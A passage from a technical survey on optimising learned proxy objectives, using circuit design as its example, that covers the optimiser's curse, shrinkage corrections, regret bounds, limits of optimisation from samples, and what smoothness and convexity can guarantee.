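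*Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024) comes closer to the question of exploitation, warning that a method which optimises only an approximation of the objective may overfit that approximation. Its remedy is to train the learned optimiser on the true objective, smoothed by random perturbations. This avoids the proxy's errors but requires a true objective that is fast enough to evaluate during training, which circuit design lacks.

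## Theory: why accuracy on past data is not enough

Wang and colleagues proved their rounding guarantee for a perfect proxy. A real proxy has errors, and whether they lead the optimiser to a bad choice depends on how large they are and which solutions they affect. Most of the theory on this concerns rewards, so in this section f is something to maximise, such as the number of LUTs an assignment saves compared with a standard design. A proxy overrates a solution if its prediction is too high and underrates it if the prediction is too low.

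### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a designer has ten assignments that all save the same number of LUTs, and a noisy but unbiased estimate of each saving. If the designer picks the assignment with the highest estimate, they pick the one with the largest error in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing the best of many noisy estimates also selects for error, so the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated.

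If each error is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's expected overestimate is the average value of the largest of n draws.

| Equally good options | Winner's expected overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, n, and never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations. A circuit with fifty multiplications has 10¹⁵ assignments, so the overestimate is at most 8.3 standard deviations.

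The options need not be equally good. Let m be the truly best option and k the one with the highest estimate. Then f̂(k) ≥ f̂(m), because k won, and f(k) ≤ f(m), because m is best. Subtracting gives

f̂(k) − f(k) ≥ f̂(m) − f(m).

The right-hand side is zero on average, since the estimate for m is unbiased and m does not depend on the errors. The winner's average overestimate therefore can't be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this average is zero only if the designer is certain to pick the best option.

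The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, but then it does no harm, because no choice is worse than another. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the winner's overestimate is 0.54, down from 0.85 when the options are equal, and the designer picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

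A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is over-optimism about value and does not imply a bad decision. The exploitation gap can be large even when the regret, the difference in true value between the best solution and the chosen one, is zero.

The errors in these examples are independent, whereas a learned proxy tends to make similar errors on similar solutions. This can weaken the curse, because any part of the error that all the options share raises or lowers every estimate equally and doesn't affect the choice. If this common part accounts for three quarters of the error variance, the winner's expected overestimate among 1,000 equally good options falls by half, from 3.24 to 1.62. Smoothness could help in this way, but only if the error, f̂ − f, varies gradually, which it doesn't when a smooth proxy is fitted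 to a rough objective.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates before comparing them. Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate's error has standard deviation σ. Given an estimate v, the best guess at the true value is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (v − m).

The fraction is less than 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards the mean, and it pulls noisier estimates further.

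With 1,000 options, m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest one averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. The fraction is one half, so its adjusted value averages 2.29. This equals the average true value of the chosen option, so the adjustment removes the whole overestimate. It works despite the selection because the adjusted value is the option's average true value given all the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates, so it adds no information about the true values.

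In that example the designer still picks the same option, because every estimate shrinks by the same factor. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose assignments save 400 LUTs on average, with a standard deviation of 100. One assignment is predicted to save 700, with an error of 200, and another is predicted to save 550, with an error of 50. The shrunk estimates are 460 and 520, so the designer picks the second assignment.

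All this depends on using the right prior, or distribution of true values. If the designer in the 1,000-option example had believed τ was 2, the adjusted value would have been 3.67, still about 1.4 too high. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably even more so after selection. The designer also needs σ for every candidate, which the test error does not provide.

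A different correction needs no prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the bias also disappears if a designer chooses an option using one set of estimates and then estimates its value using a second, independent and unbiased set. A designer could apply this by fitting two proxies to separate halves of the data. But each would be less accurate than a proxy fitted to all of it, and two networks of the same design may well share errors far from the data.

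Neither correction is certain to improve the choice itself. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomised experiments, the uncorrected estimates should do well at minimising regret because they use the whole dataset to find the best option.

### A bound on regret

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on regret that makes no assumption about how the errors arise. Let X* be the best solution and X̂ the one with the highest predicted value. Then

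f(X*) − f(X̂) ≤ min over X of { [f(X*) − f(X)] + [f(X) − f̂(X)] } + max over X of [f̂(X) − f(X)].

The first bracket inside the minimum is how far X falls short of the best solution, and the second is how much the proxy underrates X. The maximum is the proxy's largest overestimate anywhere.

To prove it, add and subtract the predicted value of the chosen solution:

f(X*) − f(X̂) = [f(X*) − f̂(X̂)] + [f̂(X̂) − f(X̂)].

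1. In the minimum, f(X) cancels and leaves f(X*) − f̂(X). This is smallest where f̂ is highest, which is at X̂. The minimum therefore equals f(X*) − f̂(X̂).
2. The remaining bracket, f̂(X̂) − f(X̂), is the exploitation gap. It can't be larger than the largest overestimate anywhere.

Regret therefore equals the minimum plus the exploitation gap. The bound uses the largest possible gap because nobody knows in advance which solution the optimiser will choose.

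The earlier table of five assignments illustrates the bound. Proxy B predicted 1,450 LUTs for its choice, 50 fewer than the best assignment uses, so the minimum is −50. Its largest overestimate of a saving is 450. The bound is therefore 400 LUTs, which equals the designer's regret from getting 1,900 instead of 1,500. Proxy A predicts 90 LUTs too many for every assignment, so its minimum is 90, its largest overestimate of a saving is −90, and both the bound and the regret are zero.

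Overestimates and underestimates therefore have very different effects. The minimum is small if the proxy does not underrate one good solution by much, however much it underrates the others, but the maximum is small only if the proxy overrates no solution by much, including solutions that nobody has measured. But ordinary training uses squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally.

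Buckman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice among 1,000 actions, each of which either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0. The first action succeeds 99 per cent of the time and was tried 10,000 times in the data. The other 999 succeed 1 per cent of the time and were tried once each. On average, about ten of these bad actions will have succeeded in their only trial and so have a perfect record. The good action almost certainly failed at least once in its 10,000 trials, so picking the action with the best record nearly always means picking a bad one.

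The estimates in this example would pass an ordinary accuracy check. The average error in the estimated payout rates, weighted by how often each action occurs in the data, is only about 0.0025, because the good action makes up 91 per cent of the data.

Buckman and colleagues argue that this worst-case bound is realistic for sequential decisions, although such bounds may not reflect typical problems. Bad strategies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data provide little information about most of them. Some bad strategies will look excellent by chance, and the optimiser will probably choose one of those.

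Data from an expert can therefore be worse for a plain optimiser than data from random behaviour, because expert data cover so few alternatives. Buckman and colleagues found that the plain optimiser did well on exploratory data and badly on data from a near-optimal player, both in a simple grid world and in small video games.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means using a proxy whose score is a lower bound on the true value everywhere. This removes overestimates, so only the minimum remains. In the example with 1,000 actions, a standard lower bound is about 0.97 for the good action, but close to zero for any other action with a single success. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not help, because the minimum rises by exactly that amount. The deduction has to be larger where there is less data, and Buckman and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to calculate it for neural networks.

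Pessimism can also reduce performance. In one of the four games, *Freeway*, the plain method was nearly optimal on data of intermediate quality, while the pessimistic method barely improved on imitating the data.

### Learnable, optimisable, but not from samples

The regret bound applies to an optimiser that maximises a fitted proxy. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, proved that for some objectives no other method can do better with the same data.

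In their setting, a method receives randomly drawn sets of elements and the true value of each set. It must output a high-value set of at most k elements. The number of samples must be polynomial in the number of elements n, meaning at most some fixed power of n, but computing time is unlimited.

Their main result is about coverage functions. When choosing k billboards, for example, the value of a set is the number of people who see at least one of them, or the total weight of those people if some count for more. These functions have diminishing returns, since a new billboard never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it.

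Coverage functions are easy to learn. A proxy fitted to polynomially many samples can be accurate to within a few per cent on nearly all fresh samples. Coverage functions are also easy to optimise if one can look up the value of any set. The greedy method picks k elements one at a time, always adding the one with the largest gain, and reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best value any k elements can achieve.

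However, no method can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best value from samples alone. If the number of people is polynomial in n, the guaranteed fraction is at most 2^(−c√(log n)) for some positive constant c, which tends to zero as n grows. If the number of people can be exponential in n, the guaranteed fraction is at most roughly n^(−1/5). These limits hold for every distribution of samples, even if the method is given the list of people each billboard reaches and lacks only the people's weights.

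### How the construction hides the best set

The proof uses one good group of elements hidden among bad groups that look the same in the samples. A simplified version has 100,000 elements, of which 1,000 form ten groups of 100. The budget k is also 100. One group, picked at random, is good, and the other nine are bad. The table gives the value of choosing elements from a single group.

| Elements chosen from the group | Value if the group is good | Value if the group is bad |
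|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 101 | 4.0 |

Both columns are coverage functions. Each good element covers its own item of weight 1, and all good elements also cover one shared item of weight 1. A bad group covers a total weight of 4. Its first element covers half of that, and each further element covers half of what is left.

The remaining 99,000 elements are masks. We divide everything the groups cover into 1,000 equal slices, and each mask covers one slice chosen at random.

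A random sample of 100 elements contains, on average, a tenth of an element from any particular group. It rarely contains more than two from the same group, and up to two, good and bad elements are worth the same, so the sample's value rarely shows which group is good. A much larger sample, such as half of all the elements, contains about 49,500 masks, which together cover every slice. Its value is 137, the total weight of everything, no matter which group is good. A proxy that always predicts 137 would be perfectly accurate on these larger samples but useless for choosing 100 elements.

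A sampled set would be revealing only if it contained many elements from one group and few masks. No sampling distribution can be designed to favour such sets, because the proof fixes the distribution before randomly assigning elements to the groups.

The simplified version reveals some information about the groups. Roughly one in 700 samples of 100 elements contains three or more from the same group, and samples of intermediate size also reveal something. In the full proof, good and bad groups have equal values for up to about log log n elements instead of two. The chance of a revealing sample then falls faster than 1/n^k for any fixed k.

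A method may still identify which elements belong together, but not which group is good. The good group is worth 101. If the method spreads its 100 choices evenly, ten fall in the good group and are worth 11, and the nine bad groups add at most 4 each, so the total is at most 47. No other way of guessing does noticeably better on average. With ten billion elements, the same formulas give 100 groups of 10,000, and the achievable share of the best value drops from 47 to 5 per cent.

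Balkanski and colleagues designed this objective to make every method fail, and nothing suggests that circuits resemble it. They also found objectives for which samples are enough. If each element adds a fixed amount, a method can estimate that amount by comparing the average value of samples with and without the element, then choose the k elements with the highest estimates. This still works fairly well when returns diminish only slightly. Suppose no element loses more than a fraction c of its stand-alone value when added to others, and samples include each element independently of the rest. The method then reaches almost (1 − c)² of the best value, which is 64 per cent for c = 0.2 and 25 per cent for c = 0.5.

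### Accuracy where the optimiser searches

Balkanski and colleagues show that the greedy method keeps its 63 per cent guarantee, up to a vanishing loss, if the proxy is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the truth on every set. No real proxy comes close to this accuracy, but some problems do not need it. For example, if a set is worth as much as its best element, samples are enough to find the best set, even though no method can learn the function everywhere.

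Qian and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which they call algorithm-dependent learnability. From polynomially many samples, it must be possible to fit a proxy that, with high probability, satisfies

(1 − β) f(X) ≤ f̂(X) ≤ (1 + β) f(X)

for every solution X that the optimiser evaluates when it runs on f̂. The number β is the largest relative error on those solutions, and errors elsewhere can be of any size.

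The greedy method evaluates few solutions. To choose 10 elements out of 100, it evaluates 100 sets in the first round, 99 in the second and so on, for a total of 955. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten.

Suppose f has diminishing returns and adding an element never lowers its value. Let X_i be the set after i rounds of optimising the proxy, and let v be any element of the best set X* that is not in X_i.

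1. Because of diminishing returns, the elements of X* that are missing from X_i would together close the gap f(X*) − f(X_i) if one added up their individual gains. There are at most k of them.
2. The greedy method evaluated X_i with v added, so the true value of that set is at most its predicted value divided by 1 − β.
3. The method chose X_{i+1} because it had the highest predicted value in that round. The prediction for X_i with v added was therefore no higher than f̂(X_{i+1}).
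4. The method also evaluated X_{i+1}, so f̂(X_{i+1}) is at most (1 + β) f(X_{i+1}).

Write q for (1 − β)/(1 + β). Together the steps give

f(X*) − f(X_i) ≤ k × [f(X_{i+1})/q − f(X_i)],

which rearranges to

f(X_{i+1}) ≥ q × [(1 − 1/k) f(X_i) + f(X*)/k].

Without errors, q is 1, and each round closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best value. Applying the inequality k times gives the guarantee for the final set, shown here for several values of β as a percentage of the best possible value.

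| Largest error β on the visited sets | Choosing 10 elements | Choosing 100 elements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 63 |
| 1 per cent | 59 | 31 |
| 5 per cent | 42 | 9 |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 4 |

The guarantee weakens quickly because β is relative to the value of the whole set, while the greedy method compares gains from single elements. When k is 100, a typical gain is about 1 per cent of the total, so an error of 1 per cent can hide it. The circuit proxy of Wu and colleagues was off by 7.4 per cent on average, so its largest error was at least that. The greedy method may do much better in practice than these worst-case figures, but the guarantee offers little assurance for a proxy with errors of that size.

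The proof relies on diminishing returns in the true objective, not on the proxy's prediction for the best set, which the optimiser may not visit. Qian and colleagues extend the result to objectives whose returns diminish only approximately, but the guarantee is weaker. Circuits may not have diminishing returns even approximately, since in the loop with eight multiplications, one move from LUTs to a DSP saved far fewer LUTs than the next.

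Qian and colleagues prove similar results for a local search that adds or removes one element at a time, and for gradient descent on convex functions, where the proxy's gradients have to be accurate rather than its values.

### Can one check the condition before deployment?

After running the greedy method on f̂, the designer could measure the true value of each of the 955 sets it evaluated, but this would defeat the purpose of the proxy. Running the greedy method directly on the true objective would take the same number of measurements and avoid the proxy's errors. At an hour per synthesis run, either would take about 40 days.

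Testing a random selection takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. If the predictions for 60 randomly chosen sets out of the 955 are all accurate, the designer can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of all the predictions are inaccurate. Almost 50 could still be inaccurate, and one may be enough to send the search in the wrong direction.

The proof suggests a check that needs fewer measurements. Overestimates matter only in step 4, which concerns the set that wins each round, so ten measurements are enough to rule out harmful overestimates in this run. Underestimates matter in step 2, for sets that contain an element of the best solution. The designer doesn't know that solution, so they can't tell which of the losing sets to measure. If the check fails and the designer refits the proxy, the optimiser may visit different solutions, so the designer has to start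 the check again.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They use the condition to motivate a new method, which builds plausible search paths from the recorded data, but they do not verify that the condition holds.

Their theorems do not cover learned optimisers, which evaluate the proxy on a changing stream of solutions throughout training. After training, though, a learned optimiser that outputs one assignment per circuit is fairly easy to test. The designer can run it on a sample of new circuits, synthesise the results and measure the average exploitation gap. This estimate applies only to circuits like those in the sample, and the designer still cannot calculate the regret, because the best assignment for each circuit is unknown.

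## Theory: what smoothness and convexity can guarantee

A proxy must be accurate on the solutions the optimiser visits, and accuracy on past data does not ensure that. A limit on slope can help because it relates the proxy's error at an unmeasured solution to its error at a measured one. From here on, f is a cost again, so the dangerous errors are predictions that are too low.

### Slope times distance

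Suppose the true cost f has Lipschitz constant L_f, meaning it changes by at most L_f per unit of distance, and the proxy f̂ has Lipschitz constant L_p. Let X be a new solution and X_i the nearest solution in the data, at distance r from X.

1. The prediction at X differs from the prediction at X_i by at most L_p × r.
2. The true cost at X differs from the true cost at X_i by at most L_f × r.
3. In the worst case the prediction and the truth move in opposite directions, and the two changes add up.

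Therefore

|f̂(X) − f(X)| ≤ |f̂(X_i) − f(X_i)| + (L_f + L_p) × r.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024), which compares learning from natural and medical images, uses the same sum of slopes in one of its proofs.

An invented example shows that the bound can be exact. Let the true cost be f(x) = 150 + 50|x − 1|, and let the optimiser choose any x from 0 to 3. The data cover only x from 0 to 1, where the cost falls steadily from 200 to 150. A natural proxy is the straight line f̂(x) = 200 − 50x, which fits every data point. Neither function has a slope steeper than 50. At x = 1.5, half a unit from the nearest data, the bound is 100 × 0.5 = 50, and the proxy is 50 too low. At x = 3 the bound is 200, and the proxy is 200 too low. The optimiser chooses x = 3 because the proxy predicts its lowest cost there, 50, but the true cost is 250, the highest in the range.

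Smoothing the proxy reduces L_p but not L_f, so even a completely flat proxy can have an error of up to L_f × r. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) points out that with one variable and evenly spaced data, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For example, if two data points are 0.1 apart with equal costs, and the true slope can be as large as 50, the true cost halfway between them may be 2.5 higher or 2.5 lower. The data are the same in both cases, so any prediction is off by at least 2.5 in one of them.

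A slope limit also cannot guarantee an improvement. If the designer knows only the data and the slope limit L_f, the lowest upper bound they can guarantee on a new solution's cost is the smallest value of f(X_i) + L_f × r_i over the recorded solutions X_i, where r_i is the distance from the new solution to X_i. This bound is never below the best recorded cost, so expecting to improve on the data requires a further assumption about the objective.

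### How far away the data are

For circuits, distance is the number of operations on which two assignments differ. The table shows the median distance from a random assignment to the nearest recorded assignment, when the recorded assignments are also random.

| Operations to assign | 200 recorded assignments | 1,000,000 recorded assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 9 |
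| 100 | 37 | 26 |

Slopes can also be large. In the loop with eight multiplications, moving three of them to LUTs added 1,361 LUTs, so at least one of those moves added 454 or more. Suppose a circuit with 50 multiplications has smaller slopes, so that one move changes the true cost by at most 300 LUTs and the prediction by at most 200. At 16 moves from the recorded assignment, the error bound is 16 × (300 + 200) = 8,000 LUTs, plus the error at the recorded assignment. A flat proxy would lower the 8,000 to 4,800. If all 50 multiplications together cost about 10,000 LUTs, even the lower figure allows an error of almost half the total.

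In a continuous space with d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest of N random points shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes four times as many points in two dimensions, 1,024 times as many in ten and about 10¹⁵ times as many in fifty.

The same arithmetic makes a smooth true objective very valuable. *SurCo* (2022), which presents a method for learning linear stand-ins for hard objectives, proves that copying the value of the nearest data point is accurate to within ε if every solution has data within a distance of ε/L_f. Halving L_f doubles that distance, so in ten dimensions it cuts the data needed by a factor of about a thousand. Choosing a smoother proxy doesn't lower L_f, though a better encoding of the solutions might. *SurCo* also leaves open whether a better predictor could need less data.

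Real data may vary in fewer independent directions than they have dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite estimates that images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, vary in only slightly more than ten such directions. This helps with predictions for new digits but less with optimisation, because a search that may change each pixel separately can leave those directions.

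In practice a designer can rarely calculate the bound. According to *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026), certifying how well the data cover a region takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions, and the bound the paper uses on how fast the slope changes is rarely available in closed form for a trained network.

### Fewer false optima, but wider ones

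Smoothness also limits the number of false optima. The error e = f̂ − f has a Lipschitz constant L_e of at most L_f + L_p. If the proxy is too low by h at some solution, it is too low everywhere within a distance of h/L_e. A deep dip in the error must therefore be wide, and if the proxy fits its data exactly, no data point lies within that distance of the solution.

Fewer dips fit into a given space when they are wider. With one variable between 0 and 1 and L_e = 8, a dip of depth 1 extends one eighth to each side, so four fit. With L_e = 4, only two do. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, the numbers for d variables are 4^d and 2^d. As a rough model, we can treat the error at each place as an independent draw from a normal distribution, as in the optimiser's curse. The last two columns give the expected largest error in standard deviations.

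| Variables | Places, L_e = 8 | Places, L_e = 4 | Largest error, L_e = 8 | Largest error, L_e = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 million | 1,000 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 11.5 | 8.0 |

Halving the slope of the error cuts the largest error by almost half with one variable, but by only 30 per cent with fifty. The smoother error with fifty variables is still a bigger problem than the rougher one with ten.

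Wide dips also have a drawback, because gradient descent can find them more easily than narrow ones. Bubeck and Sellke rely on the fact that, for many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a limited slope stays close to its average except on an exponentially small share of inputs. If that function is the error, random tests will hardly ever find a large error.

Suppose the solutions are points on a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, and the proxy is too low by 100x₁ LUTs, where x₁ is the first coordinate. This error is linear, so it could hardly change more gradually. Its typical size is 10 LUTs, and it exceeds 50 at fewer than one random point in 100,000. The error has no narrow pits, but wherever the true cost is fairly level, the proxy slopes steadily down towards the point where x₁ = 1. A search that follows this slope goes straight to the point where the proxy is most wrong,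 100 LUTs too low.

### The error has to be smooth, not the proxy

Forcing a proxy to be smoother than the true objective causes errors. In the eight-multiplication loop, two neighbouring assignments differ by 280 LUTs. A proxy that can change by at most 100 LUTs per move must understate that difference by at least 180, so it is wrong by at least 90 LUTs on at least one of them, even if both are in the training data. In the slope-and-distance bound, lowering L_p below L_f shrinks the second term but raises the first.

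The bound is also needlessly loose when the truth and the proxy are steep in the same places. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) states it for the error itself:

|e(X)| ≤ |e(X_i)| + L_e × r.

Suppose the true cost is 1000x. The proxy 1000x + 5 is just as steep, but its error is 5 everywhere, so optimising it gives the same solution as optimising the true cost. A proxy that always predicts 500 is flat, but its error changes by 1000 for each unit of x.

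The slope of the error also limits the regret from choosing X̂ instead of the best solution, X*. Since f = f̂ − e,

f(X̂) − f(X*) = [f̂(X̂) − f̂(X*)] + [e(X*) − e(X̂)].

The first bracket can't be positive if X̂ has the lowest predicted cost. The second is at most L_e times the distance between the two solutions. A constant error cancels, and the bound doesn't depend on how steep the proxy is. In practice, it is better to model known jumps in the objective, so that only gradual differences are left to learn. If the proxy smooths over those jumps, they remain in the error.

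Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, built an algorithm on this distinction. It minimises a convex objective whose gradient (its slope in every direction at once) is hard to obtain, with the help of a proxy that is easy to evaluate. They assume that the gradient of the difference between the two functions changes at a rate of at most δ. Each step of the algorithm takes one noisy gradient of the true objective, then approximately minimises the proxy plus two terms, one that corrects the proxy's gradient at the current point and one that penalises moving far from that point.

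Leaving out constant factors, the number of true gradients needed to get within ε of the optimum is

δB²/ε + σ²B²/ε²,

where B is the distance from the starting point to the optimum and σ measures the noise. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses no proxy, has a guarantee of the same form, but with the true objective's own rate of slope change, H, in place of δ. If H = 100, δ = 1, B = 1, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the count falls from 10,100 to 200. A very rough objective costs nothing extra as long as the proxy is rough in the same way.

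Woodworth and colleagues give an example from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. Giving every training example the same label produces a proxy whose minimum is meaningless. But the labels do not affect how the slope of the loss changes, so δ is zero and the proxy is ideal for the algorithm.

The result does not carry over to offline optimisation, because when δ is zero the error can still be a straight line of any steepness, like the one on the sphere. The algorithm corrects for this error by measuring the true slope at every step, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. Woodworth and colleagues warn that minimising a proxy directly can bias the result. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures, with a proxy made from 2,560 of them. Training on the proxy alone stalled at 65 per cent test accuracy, and using the proxy together with the full set did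 better.

### Convex objectives can be learnable and still out of reach

Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, proved that convexity does not in general make up for missing data, even though every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. They constructed a class of convex functions, with values between 0 and 1, that a proxy can learn to any desired average accuracy. Qian and colleagues, who restate the theorem, note that the data needed for this grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. An algorithm that can query exact values at any point can also minimise these functions quickly. But no algorithm can get appreciably closer than 0.5 to the minimum value from a polynomial number of random samples.

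The reason is similar to the one for coverage functions. A hidden grouping of the variables determines where the minimum is. The samples contain enough information about the grouping to predict nearly all values well, but not enough to identify the part that the minimum depends on.

Balkanski and Singer also proved strong lower bounds for functions with a limited slope, and for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere at no less than some fixed rate, as x² does but |x| does not. So the true objective can have both properties that people hope to give a proxy and still be impossible to optimise from a reasonable amount of data. This agrees with the slope-and-distance bound, which requires exponentially many data points to cover a high-dimensional space.

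The theorem matters for the conjecture because it applies to every way of fitting a proxy, whether smooth, convex or entry-wise concave. No algorithm can succeed because the missing information is not in the data. But this is a worst-case result, and Balkanski and Singer also found classes of functions and distributions for which a polynomial number of samples is enough.

### Slightly wrong values

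The difficulty may come only from having random samples. *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles* (Singer and Vondrák, 2015) studies an easier setting, in which the algorithm can request the value of any solution and receives an answer that is wrong by at most a small amount. A proxy with a small worst-case error gives answers of this kind.

Their construction is simple enough to follow with numbers. Take 10,000 variables between 0 and 1 and split them at random into two halves, A and B. The true cost is

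f(x) = 1/2 + (sum of the variables in A − sum of the variables in B)/10,000.

This is a linear function, the simplest kind of convex function. Its minimum is 0, where every variable in A is 0 and every variable in B is 1. The algorithm does not know which variables are in A and which are in B. The answer is exactly 1/2 whenever the two sums differ by at most 500, and the true value otherwise, so no answer is wrong by more than 0.05.

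For any solution that the algorithm picks without knowing the split, the two sums will almost certainly be close. The standard deviation of their difference is at most about 50, so a difference above 500 has a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰. The algorithm can make a billion queries and will get the answer 1/2 every time, so it learns nothing about A and B. The solution it ends up with has a true cost of at least 0.45, which means that an error of 0.05 has made the result worse by nearly half the range.

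Singer and Vondrák showed that errors slightly larger than 1/√n, where n is the number of variables, can make any algorithm fail unless it uses exponentially many queries. They also cite an algorithm by Belloni and colleagues that needs only polynomially many queries when the errors are of order 1/n.

### When the proxy is convex too

The erroneous answers in this example do not form a convex function, because they are flat around the centre and fall further out. In a convex function, a flat region is always the minimum. Singer and Vondrák note that the usual guarantees still hold if the erroneous function is itself convex.

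If f̂ is convex, a standard method such as gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to its global minimum. If f̂ is also within ε of f everywhere, the value of f at that point is at most 2ε above the true optimum, by the earlier calculation for imperfect proxies. With 10,000 variables and ε = 0.05, a convex proxy leads to a value of f of at most 0.1 instead of at least 0.45. The 2ε bound holds at the global minimum of any proxy with a worst-case error of ε, and convexity ensures that a standard method can find that minimum.

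This is a real advantage, but it requires a small worst-case error, which a limited dataset often can't ensure, and a true objective that is nearly convex. The earlier two-valley cost, (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, equals −0.3 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 0.3 at x = 1. A convex proxy's value at 0 can't exceed the average of its values at −1 and 1. For the true cost, that average is 0 and the value at x = 0 is 1, so any convex proxy is wrong by at least 0.5 at one of these three points. The guarantee of 2ε is then 1 at best, which is too loose to distinguish the better valley from the worse one, since they differ by about 0.6.

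Convexity also has a drawback when the proxy is wrong, because the optimiser then reaches the proxy's exact minimum. In the one-variable example, both the true cost and the straight-line proxy are convex. A search that starts at x = 1 and stops at 1.5 has an exploitation gap of 50, while one that runs to the end reaches x = 3 and has a gap of 200. An unrestricted proxy might have had a bump that stopped the search early, at a better solution, but only by luck, and a bump can just as easily keep a search away from a good solution. Because a convex proxy has no such bumps, its accuracy at the minimum matters more.

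Along any straight line, the slope of a convex cost never decreases, so a convex cost that fits the data can fall no faster beyond the last data point than it did between the last two. An unrestricted network can fall much faster there, and so can a concave cost, whose slope never increases. A convex cost can still dip between data points, whereas a concave one can't, which is why the rounding of Wang and colleagues needs concavity. The straight-line proxy obeyed the limit for convex costs and still predicted 50 where the truth was 250, so this limit does not rule out large errors.

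### Accurate slopes along the path

Qian and colleagues prove a guarantee for convex objectives that holds whatever the proxy's shape. It applies their condition of algorithm-dependent learnability, which requires the proxy to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. The optimiser here is projected gradient descent, which steps against the proxy's gradient and, if that takes it out of the permitted region, moves to the nearest permitted point. It returns the average of all the points it has visited.

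Let the true cost be convex with a slope of at most G, and let D be the largest distance between two permitted points. At every visited point, the proxy's gradient may differ from the true one by at most ζ. After T steps, the true cost of the answer exceeds the optimum by at most

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

The proof goes as follows.

1. On the straight line from a visited point to the best solution, a convex cost can't fall faster than its slope at the visited point indicates. The excess cost of that point is therefore at most this slope times the distance.
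2. Using the proxy's slope instead of the true one changes the product by at most ζ × D.
3. When the product is large, a step against the proxy's gradient brings the search closer to the best solution, apart from a small overshoot. The distance starts at no more than D and can't fall below zero, so the product can't stay large for long. With a suitable step size, its average over T steps is at most (G + ζ)D/√T.
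4. Because the true cost is convex, the average of the visited points costs no more than the points do on average.

With G and D both equal to 1, the bound takes these values.

| Gradient error ζ | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

More steps help until the gradient error dominates. The proxy need not be convex, and its values can be off by any constant. The condition restricts the slope of the error at the points the optimiser visits, so the error again has to be smooth. Balkanski and Singer's result does not contradict the theorem, because no method can use a polynomial number of samples from their functions to produce a proxy that meets the condition.

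A good argument for a smooth proxy is that accurate values do not guarantee accurate slopes. Let the true cost be x² and the proxy x² + 0.01 sin(1000x). The proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is wrong by up to 10, and gradient descent gets stuck in the nearest ripple. A limit on how fast the slope changes prevents this. Suppose the error is at most ε everywhere and its slope changes at a rate of at most K. If the error's slope has size s at some point, it keeps its sign for a distance of s/K on both sides. Over that stretch the error changes by at least s²/K, which can't be more than 2ε, so s is at most √(2εK). With ε = 0.01 and K = 4, the proxy's slope is wrong by at most 0.28 instead of 10.

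K is large for a wavy proxy and small when the slopes of both the proxy and the true objective change gradually. This is a reason to prefer smooth proxies when the search follows gradients. However, the argument assumes that the proxy's values are already accurate everywhere, and it offers no protection against a wide, deep false optimum.

Even a small error in the proxy's gradient matters near the optimum, where the true gradient may shrink towards zero. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* notes that once this error is as large as the true gradient, steps may fail to lower the true cost. Methods that check each step against the true cost can tolerate an imperfect proxy, according to the same paper, but offline optimisation can't make that check.

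### What a smooth fit costs in model size

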